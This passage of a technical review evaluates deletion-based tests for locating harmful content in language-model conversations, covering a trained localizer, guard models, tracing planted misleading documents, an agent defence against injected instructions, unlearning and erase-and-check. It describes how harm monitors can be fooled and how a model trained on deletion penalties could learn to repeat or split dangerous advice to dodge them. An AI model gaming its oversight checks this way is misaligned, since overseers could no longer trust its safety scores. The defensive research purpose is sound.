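The remaining conversation had a weak span, and both readers considered it unsafe. In nearly half of the conversations without a span, neither reader saw a failure, so there may have been nothing to find. Both readers considered 36 of the conversations without a span unsafe. In 12 of these, replacing a whole turn lowered the score enough, but in the other 24, no tested replacement did. Those 24 are about a fifth of the 117 conversations that both readers considered unsafe, and they are the most likely cases of redundancy or an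 incomplete search.

### A trained localizer against the plain deletion test

Subramanian and colleagues used these labels to train MTAG-Probe, a network of about 400 million parameters. It gives a whole conversation an unsafe score, then gives separate scores to each user turn and each token in those turns. Once trained, it finds evidence without deletions.

The two readers also listed the user turns they considered essential to the failure, before seeing what the probe had highlighted. The comparison uses the 117 conversations that both considered unsafe. Each method picked as many turns as the probe had, and scored a hit if its picks included at least one turn from each reader's list. Precision is the share of a method's picks that were on either list.

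| Method | Hits | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe | 99.1% | 76.2% |
| Leave-one-turn-out | 70.9% | 52.0% |
| Random turns | 34.8% | 29.4% |
| List of risky words | 18.8% | 13.8% |

Leave-one-turn-out is the plain deletion test applied to user turns, with the probe as the scorer. It found relevant turns twice as often as chance, so the drops in score contain information about what people blame. But it missed in 34 conversations, and the probe succeeded in 33 of those. Both methods used the same network, so the difference can't come from how well the network processes the conversation. The probe probably did better because it was trained on labels obtained by replaying conversations, while leave-one-turn-out only rescored a fixed text.

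The hit rate is a lenient measure because a single shared turn counts as a hit. About a quarter of the probe's picks were on neither reader's list. The word list did worse than chance, which suggests that the readers weren't just marking alarming words.

Measured against the benchmark's own labels, the probe's F1 for identifying turns was 63.6%, compared with 35.6% for the model that had produced the harmful reply and 39.5% for a judge model. The probe's F1 for spans was 91.5%, but marking every character would give an F1 of about 90% on a similar subset of the test data, where 82.4% of the scored characters were evidence.

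The probe also produces false positives. It marked at least one turn in 26.6% of the 237 conversations without labelled evidence. Some of those marks may be correct, because at least 55 of these conversations were unsafe but the search had found no turn in them. The benign conversations with alarming language have no unsafe turns to miss, and the probe marked at least one turn in 42.2% of them. The two language models did much worse, at 82% and 94%.

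Good detection was again a poor guide to good localization. When the researchers removed the part of the network that combines information across turns, average precision for detecting unsafe conversations rose slightly, from 94.5% to 97.5%, but F1 for localizing turns fell from 61.9% to 50.6%.

### Deleting the same amount of other text

Any large deletion can change a verdict, so a localizer's deletions need a matched control. Subramanian and colleagues let every method delete 15% of the user's words, left the assistant's replies unchanged, and counted how often the probe's verdict on the 182 unsafe conversations changed to "safe".

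| Words deleted | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Ranked highest by MTAG-Probe | 48.4% |
| Same turns and span lengths, random positions | 44.0% |
| From the turns ranked highest by leave-one-turn-out | 36.8% |
| Random words | 11.2% |
| Ranked highest by the list of risky words | 1.1% |

The probe's result is circular because the same network chose the words and judged the effect. The control that uses the same turns and span lengths is more useful. It did almost as well as the probe, so most of the effect comes from finding the right turns. When the researchers protected the user's final request from deletion, the probe and the control tied at 35.7%. These results give little evidence that the probe finds the right words within a turn.

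Deleting random words is a weaker control because scattered gaps usually destroy less information than continuous ones, as Song and colleagues found with pictures. A localizer that removes whole phrases could therefore outperform random word deletion without correctly locating the harm. For the medicine reply, a fair control for a deleted sentence is another whole sentence of similar length, rather than six words from different places.

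### Replaying the conversation

Regenerating the replies removes much of the circularity, because the model's new behaviour is evidence that doesn't come from the probe. Subramanian and colleagues deleted 15% of the user's words and had the original model regenerate every later reply. They repeated this with three random seeds and also replayed the unedited conversations for comparison.

Without any edit, only 99 of the 182 conversations still ended in an unsafe reply according to the judges used to build the benchmark, and only 51 did according to Gemma-4-31B, a judge with no role in building it. The researchers measured the effect of deletion on these remaining cases.

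| Words deleted | Final reply became safe, original judges | Final reply became safe, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked highest by MTAG-Probe | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Random words | 49.5% | 43.1% |
| Ranked highest by the list of risky words | 33.5% | 39.9% |

In the control, deleting random words made nearly half of the replies safe, perhaps because the damaged requests were hard to follow or because the new runs went differently. Not all of the 84.3% can therefore be attributed to the localization. The probe's advantage over random deletion is still large, at 35 points under the original judges and 41 under Gemma, which didn't help to create the labels. On a stricter measure that covers all the regenerated replies, the probe succeeded in 55.8% and 70.4% of cases, against about 27% for random words.

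The replays didn't include the control with random positions in the same turns, so they support the probe's choice of turns more than its choice of words.

### Trying another guard

Rescoring the edited text with a different scorer can show whether a drop in the score depends on quirks of the first scorer. Subramanian and colleagues applied the probe to Geometry, a collection of multi-turn attacks from other researchers, and scored the edited conversations with two outside guards. Deleting the 15% of words the probe ranked highest changed 50.6% of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts to safe, while deleting random words changed 17.7%. For ShieldGemma, the figures were 28.7% and 15.2%. The effect appears with both guards but is much larger with Llama Guard.

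The guards also differed in which conversations they flagged as unsafe. Of 8,057 harmful conversations, Llama Guard flagged 926 and ShieldGemma flagged 1,029. Both flagged only 255, or 15% of the 1,700 that at least one guard flagged. Each guard's results therefore describe a largely different set of conversations, which may explain part of the gap between 50.6% and 28.7%.

A tester can use one guard to confirm the other's result on only about a quarter of the conversations that either guard flags. If the second guard already rates the full text as safe, its score has little room to fall, so a small drop is not evidence against the localization.

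## What an oversight pipeline can use deletion tests for

Misidentifying the harmful sentence does more damage in some uses than in others. A moderator who is shown the wrong sentence loses a few seconds, but if a pipeline cuts the wrong sentence and sends the rest of the reply to a user, the user may take twelve tablets. The uses below are ordered from least to most demanding.

### Pointing a reviewer to a passage

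Suppose a guard flags a 40-sentence reply, and the pipeline highlights the sentence whose deletion lowers the guard's score most, so that a moderator knows where to start. Highlighting a harmless sentence does little damage if the moderator reads on, but a moderator who reads only that sentence may clear a harmful reply. Redundancy makes this more likely. In the medicine reply, deleting any one dose sentence lowers the score so little that random variation could put the highlight on "Store it dry".

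*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a similar problem in a pipeline that screens skills, which are files of instructions for AI agents. The pipeline ranks the passages of each file by how much attention a small language model gives them, then sends only the top few to a judge. Sending fewer passages gives the judge less to read but may leave out the malicious one. Showing a human reviewer the whole reply with several passages highlighted can avoid most of this problem.

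An oversight pipeline can also choose the highlights by methods other than deletion. Localizers such as MTAG-Probe need no deletions once trained, and *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) presents a detector that can score every token from a language model's internal activity.

### Auditing a guard for reliance on innocent words

Deletion tests most directly show what the verdict depends on, which is what an auditor wants to know. They can easily check whether a suspicion is false by testing harmless sentences that contain the suspect word, as Balkır and colleagues did.

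It is worse to conclude that a biased guard is unbiased. Leave-one-out tests can lead to this mistake when the text also contains an insult that would trigger the guard by itself. Keep-only tests, which score a segment with everything else removed, are better at exposing the bias.

Reward models need the same audit before anyone uses them as harm scorers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that these models systematically devalue references to minority groups. If the reward's sign is flipped to give a harm score, the name of such a group could look harmful.

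### Choosing what to redact or rewrite

A pipeline that cuts text based on deletion tests can remove useful text or leave harmful text in place. For example, removing only the top-ranked sentence from the medicine reply leaves in the instruction to take a dozen tablets. Scoring the edited reply again would catch this. It wouldn't catch a cut that lowers the score only because the gap makes the scorer less accurate, since the pipeline used the same scorer to choose the cut.

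A rewrite can also pass the guard by changing the subject, as some of LLaDA-Guard's rewritten prompts did. For a short reply, generating a new one from scratch is often safer.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) shows that an editor can easily look precise when it isn't. The researchers took 111 passages that an assistant had written in 30 conversations, removed them one at a time, and had the model regenerate its final answer. They called a passage harmful if removing it made the answers more accurate, so the experiment concerns mistakes rather than safety. On average, removal barely changed accuracy (+0.020). For sixteen passages, removal changed accuracy by at least 0.25 in either direction, but chance alone would have produced about nine such cases.

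In one test, an automatic editor in the same study removed all seven harmful passages by deleting nearly everything, including every useful passage. A tester who counted only the harmful passages removed would have given it a perfect score.

### Tracing a bad output to a source document

An investigator may want to find which retrieved document caused a model's bad answer. The deletion test then removes documents instead of parts of the reply, and the score is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Removing a harmless document from the database is a nuisance, but leaving in the one that caused the bad answer is worse, because the next user may get the same answer.

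Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on this task in *TracLLM*. In one experiment, they planted five copies of a text that made the model answer a question wrongly, then used each method to pick the five passages most responsible for the answer. These are the results on MuSiQue, a set of questions about long documents. Recall is the share of the planted passages that a method found.

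| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Shapley estimate | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| Keep-only | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |

Leave-one-out failed because deleting one copy left four others that kept the wrong answer likely. Keep-only did as well as TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time. Recall couldn't reach 1 because some copies ran across two passages and each method could name only five passages.

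When the wrong answer instead depended on two planted texts together, keep-only had a recall of 0.14, compared with 0.95 for TracLLM. TracLLM's precision was 0.43, which is close to the maximum for a method that must name five passages when only about two are responsible.

TracLLM searches the context by dividing it into groups, scoring each one and keeping the *K* highest-scoring groups. It then splits those in half and repeats the process until each group is a single passage. Each group's score is the highest of its leave-one-out, keep-only and modified Shapley values. The modified Shapley value averages only the largest 20% of a group's contributions, because a text that depends on another adds little when the other is absent.

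Wang and colleagues prove that the search with ordinary Shapley values finds every responsible passage when the answer requires all of them or when any one of them is enough, provided *K* is at least the number of responsible passages. These cases match the split dose and the repeated dose, respectively, but the proof doesn't cover mixtures of the two.

They also checked the result by having the model answer again. With three planted copies, removing the five passages TracLLM had flagged cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 3%. With ten copies, they repeated the search until the answer changed, which took about two rounds on average. An investigator should also ask the question with no documents. If the model still gives the bad answer, it may have learned that answer in training.

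Wang and colleagues recommend TracLLM for investigations after the event because it is slow. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, run leave-one-out live by testing only before an AI agent takes a high-stakes action, such as sending a message. For the user's request and for each untrusted document, they calculate

support(*X*) = [ln *p*(action | context) − ln *p*(action | context without *X*)] / (tokens in the action)

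A small model calculates all the probabilities in one batch. If a document supports the action about as much as the user's request does, or more, the system removes suspicious instructions from that document and asks the agent to decide again. On two benchmarks, this stopped nearly all attacks while leaving the agent almost as useful and fast as before.

Cleaning the document is often not enough, because the agent's earlier reasoning may already justify the bad action. Kim and colleagues therefore also blank out the reasoning that followed the document. Two documents with the same instruction could still each show little support for the action, because deleting one leaves the other in place. Comparing their support with that of the user's request gives some protection, because the request should show little support too.

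### Selecting targets for unlearning

Unlearning changes a model's weights so that it stops producing certain content. Choosing the wrong target is a more serious mistake here because the change affects every later conversation. The mistake can damage harmless abilities and leave the harmful one intact.

In *SafeLLM*, Li and colleagues define a token's impact as its leave-one-out drop, the fall in a toxicity score when they remove the token. But their algorithm chooses its target using a different score. It multiplies how strongly the network's feedforward layers (which store much of what a model knows) promote each token by the logarithm of the token's probability, then picks the token with the highest product. Since the logarithm of a probability is never positive, the formula as printed would rank a token lower the more those layers promote it, though the code may differ.

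SafeLLM then finds the layer that contributes most to the token and changes its weights *W* by an amount Δ that minimizes

‖(*W* + Δ)*K*<sub>harm</sub> − *V*‖² subject to ‖Δ*K*<sub>safe</sub>‖ ≤ θ‖*K*<sub>safe</sub>‖

*K*<sub>harm</sub> represents the inputs that lead to the harmful token, *V* the output that should replace it, and *K*<sub>safe</sub> the inputs whose results should stay the same. The parameter θ limits how much harmless behaviour may change. On the language model Vicuna-7B, θ = 0.2 cut the attack success rate from 84.1% to 3.1%. Raising θ to 0.5 cut it to 1.3%, but the model's win rate on ordinary tasks fell from 66.6% to 45.8%.

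These results don't show that the method found the right token. Li and colleagues didn't try a randomly chosen token for comparison, and three unlearning methods that don't trace tokens did about as well. On one set of test questions, attacks on Vicuna-7B succeeded 6.2% of the time after SafeLLM and between 6.5% and 8.7% after the other methods. On Llama 2, one of the other methods did better than SafeLLM (6.9% against 7.9%).

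In *FORGE*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use leave-one-out to choose which token position to repair. They score a model's output as it grows, stop when toxicity passes a threshold, and delete each of the last five tokens, one at a time. At the position where deletion lowers toxicity most, they try 30 alternative tokens and change the weights so that the most likely non-toxic one becomes the model's top choice. They then regenerate the whole output and undo the change if toxicity has risen by more than 0.02. This check rejects repairs that only move the toxicity later in the output.

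Hsu and colleagues' repairs reduced toxicity by 70.5% to 93.7% across five small models. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by at most 20.4%. However, the test prompts mentioned demographic groups, and the researchers used the same kind of toxicity signal to choose the repair targets and to evaluate the repairs. If naming a group was enough to raise the toxicity score, a repair could teach the model to avoid the name and still appear successful.

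Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, provide the kind of control that SafeLLM lacks. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on bad medical advice, and it then gave misaligned answers to 8.6% of unrelated questions. When the training objective left out the 40% of response tokens with the highest attribution scores, the rate fell to 0.4%. When it left out a random 40%, the rate was 8.0%. The scores measured how much an earlier round of fine-tuning had raised each token's probability, so this isn't a test of deletion. The control is also imperfect, because the high-scoring tokens were harder to predict and so carried more of the training signal.

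Developers who choose target tokens by eye may pick the wrong ones. In Llama, medical terms scored low, while words of unjustified certainty, such as "completely" and "perfectly", scored high. In "a dozen daily is fine for any adult", a developer might target "dozen" when "fine" and "any" did more to spread the bad behaviour.

Deleting a single target may also change too little to show an effect. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) found that intervening on whole layers significantly affected harmful output, but intervening on individual neurons did not.

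### Declaring the remaining text safe

A low harm score after a cut does not prove that the rest of the reply is safe. A developer who treats it as proof risks approving dangerous text and sending it to the user. Most of the known failures of deletion tests can cause this error, as can a cut that removes a warning the reader needed.

One deletion method comes with a guarantee, but it covers detecting harmful prompts, not showing which parts of an output make it harmful. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check to catch harmful prompts that someone has disguised by adding text. In its simplest form, it runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to *d* tokens. If the filter flags any version, erase-and-check flags the prompt.

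Let *P* be a harmful prompt and α any added ending of at most *d* tokens. The guarantee is

share of *P* + α that erase-and-check flags ≥ share of *P* that the filter flags

This guarantee holds because one of the shortened versions is exactly *P*, so if the filter flags *P*, erase-and-check must flag *P* + α. A filter built on Llama 2 flagged 92% of the harmful prompts in their original form, so erase-and-check will flag at least 92% of them with any such ending. A smaller classifier trained for the task reached 100% on 120 prompts. Other versions of the method erase tokens from anywhere in the prompt and have the same guarantee.

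The guarantee covers only harmful prompts that the filter catches in their original form, and it doesn't protect safe prompts from false alarms. In tests with up to 20 erased tokens, the two filters passed 97% and 98% of safe prompts. Each extra version checked adds another chance of a false alarm. If a filter had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each version, checking 821 versions of a safe text would raise a false alarm 56% of the time. Kumar and colleagues reduced the problem in their smaller classifier by including shortened safe prompts in its training data.

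Erase-and-check also doesn't locate the harm. It returns only a yes or a no, and several shortened versions may trigger the flag. More importantly, it looks for deletions that *raise* the harm score, while a localization test looks for deletions that lower it. When the method works as intended, it deletes the tokens that disguised the harmful text, and the harmful text remains.

The method also wouldn't work well on replies. "Never take twelve a day" is good advice, but erasing "never" leaves a dangerous instruction, so the method could flag the warning as harmful.

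The safest way to approve an edited reply is to treat it as a new one. The developer closes the gaps left by the deletions so that the reply reads normally, then has a separate guard judge it against the prompt, and adds a human check where a mistake could injure someone. The developer uses the deletion test only to find a possible edit and relies on these checks to approve it.

### A protocol for harder cases

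The following protocol combines checks from different experiments. Each check is aimed at a known failure, but no study has tested the protocol as a whole.

1. **Score the full reply repeatedly.** Use about 20 runs, or fewer if the guard is stable.
2. **Use at least two removal rules.** For example, cut each sentence, then try an infill in its place.
3. **Delete matched random segments.** Test some known cases too. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* checked its method on a passage with no content (an effect of +0.033, which could be noise), a planted harmful one (+0.368) and one that contained the answer (−0.447).
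4. **Delete groups as well as single segments.** Start with pairs.
5. **Run keep-only tests.** Score each suspect sentence alone with the prompt. *SpanGuard* (2026), a defence for AI agents, judges blocks of text separately because the surrounding text can interfere with a judge that reads everything at once.
6. **Use a second scorer.** Choose one that also flags the full reply.
7. **Regenerate the text if the question is why the model wrote it.**
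8. **Report "no location found" when the results conflict.** The reply may still be harmful, so this result should send it to a person and never clear it.

For the medicine reply, the pair deletions and keep-only tests would reveal the repeated dose. The report should then state that either sentence is enough to make the reply dangerous, so an editor must remove both. If a reply is dangerous because it leaves out a warning, the report should state that no sentence is responsible and suggest testing the reply with the warning added.

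The table shows the main costs for a reply of 40 sentences.

| Test | Cost |
|---|---|
| Full reply and every single deletion | 41 scorings |
| Every pair | 780 more scorings |
| Every possible subset | About 1.1 trillion scorings |
| Resampling with 100 rollouts per sentence | 4,000 generations, plus scoring each one |

The protocol is practical with a small guard model if regeneration is left out. Twenty runs of the full reply, 80 single deletions under two rules, 40 keep-only tests, 780 pairs and 20 random controls add up to 940 scorings, or 1,880 with a second scorer. A moderation service couldn't do this for every message, but it could for a serious incident. For routine highlighting, 41 scorings and 40 keep-only tests would catch many repeated harms.

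### Training a model against the test

A developer might want to go further and use the drops as a training signal, penalizing the sentence responsible for the harm instead of the whole reply. The closest tested case is Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, who trained a model to cite the sentences in a document that support its statements. For a statement *r*, a document *C* and cited sentences *E*, the reward was

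reward = ln *p*(*r* | *E*) − ln *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

The reward is high when the cited sentences are enough to produce the statement and the rest of the document isn't. Using it raised the average F1 for citations from 73.8 to 77.9. But Chuang and colleagues noticed that the model could also raise its reward just by citing more text. They added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training data so that length alone wouldn't identify the better answer. The average citation still grew from 83.5 to 105.7 tokens, though some of that growth may have been useful.

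They didn't train on harm scores, so what follows is an inference. Suppose a developer penalizes each sentence in proportion to how much deleting it alone lowers the harm score. If the medicine reply gives the dangerous dose only in sentence 2, deleting that sentence lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.05, and the penalty is based on a drop of 0.89. If the model repeats the dangerous advice in sentence 3, the harm score rises to 0.96, but the penalty nearly disappears because deleting sentence 2 now lowers the score by only 0.01 and deleting sentence 3 lowers it by only 0.02.

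Penalizing keep-only scores would create the opposite incentive. In the split-dose reply, the two sentences score 0.10 and 0.08 alone, while the full reply scores 0.93. A model could reduce its penalty by dividing one dangerous instruction between two sentences. Using both penalties together would still miss a reply that uses a series of true statements to imply that a dangerous dose is safe.

The model could learn to do this without intending to, because training strengthens whatever earns a better reward, and some replies will repeat or divide their harmful content by chance. Basing the penalty on the full reply's score avoids these particular incentives, because spreading the harm doesn't lower that score. It also keeps the deletion test out of training, so the developer can still use it to investigate the replies the trained model gets wrong.
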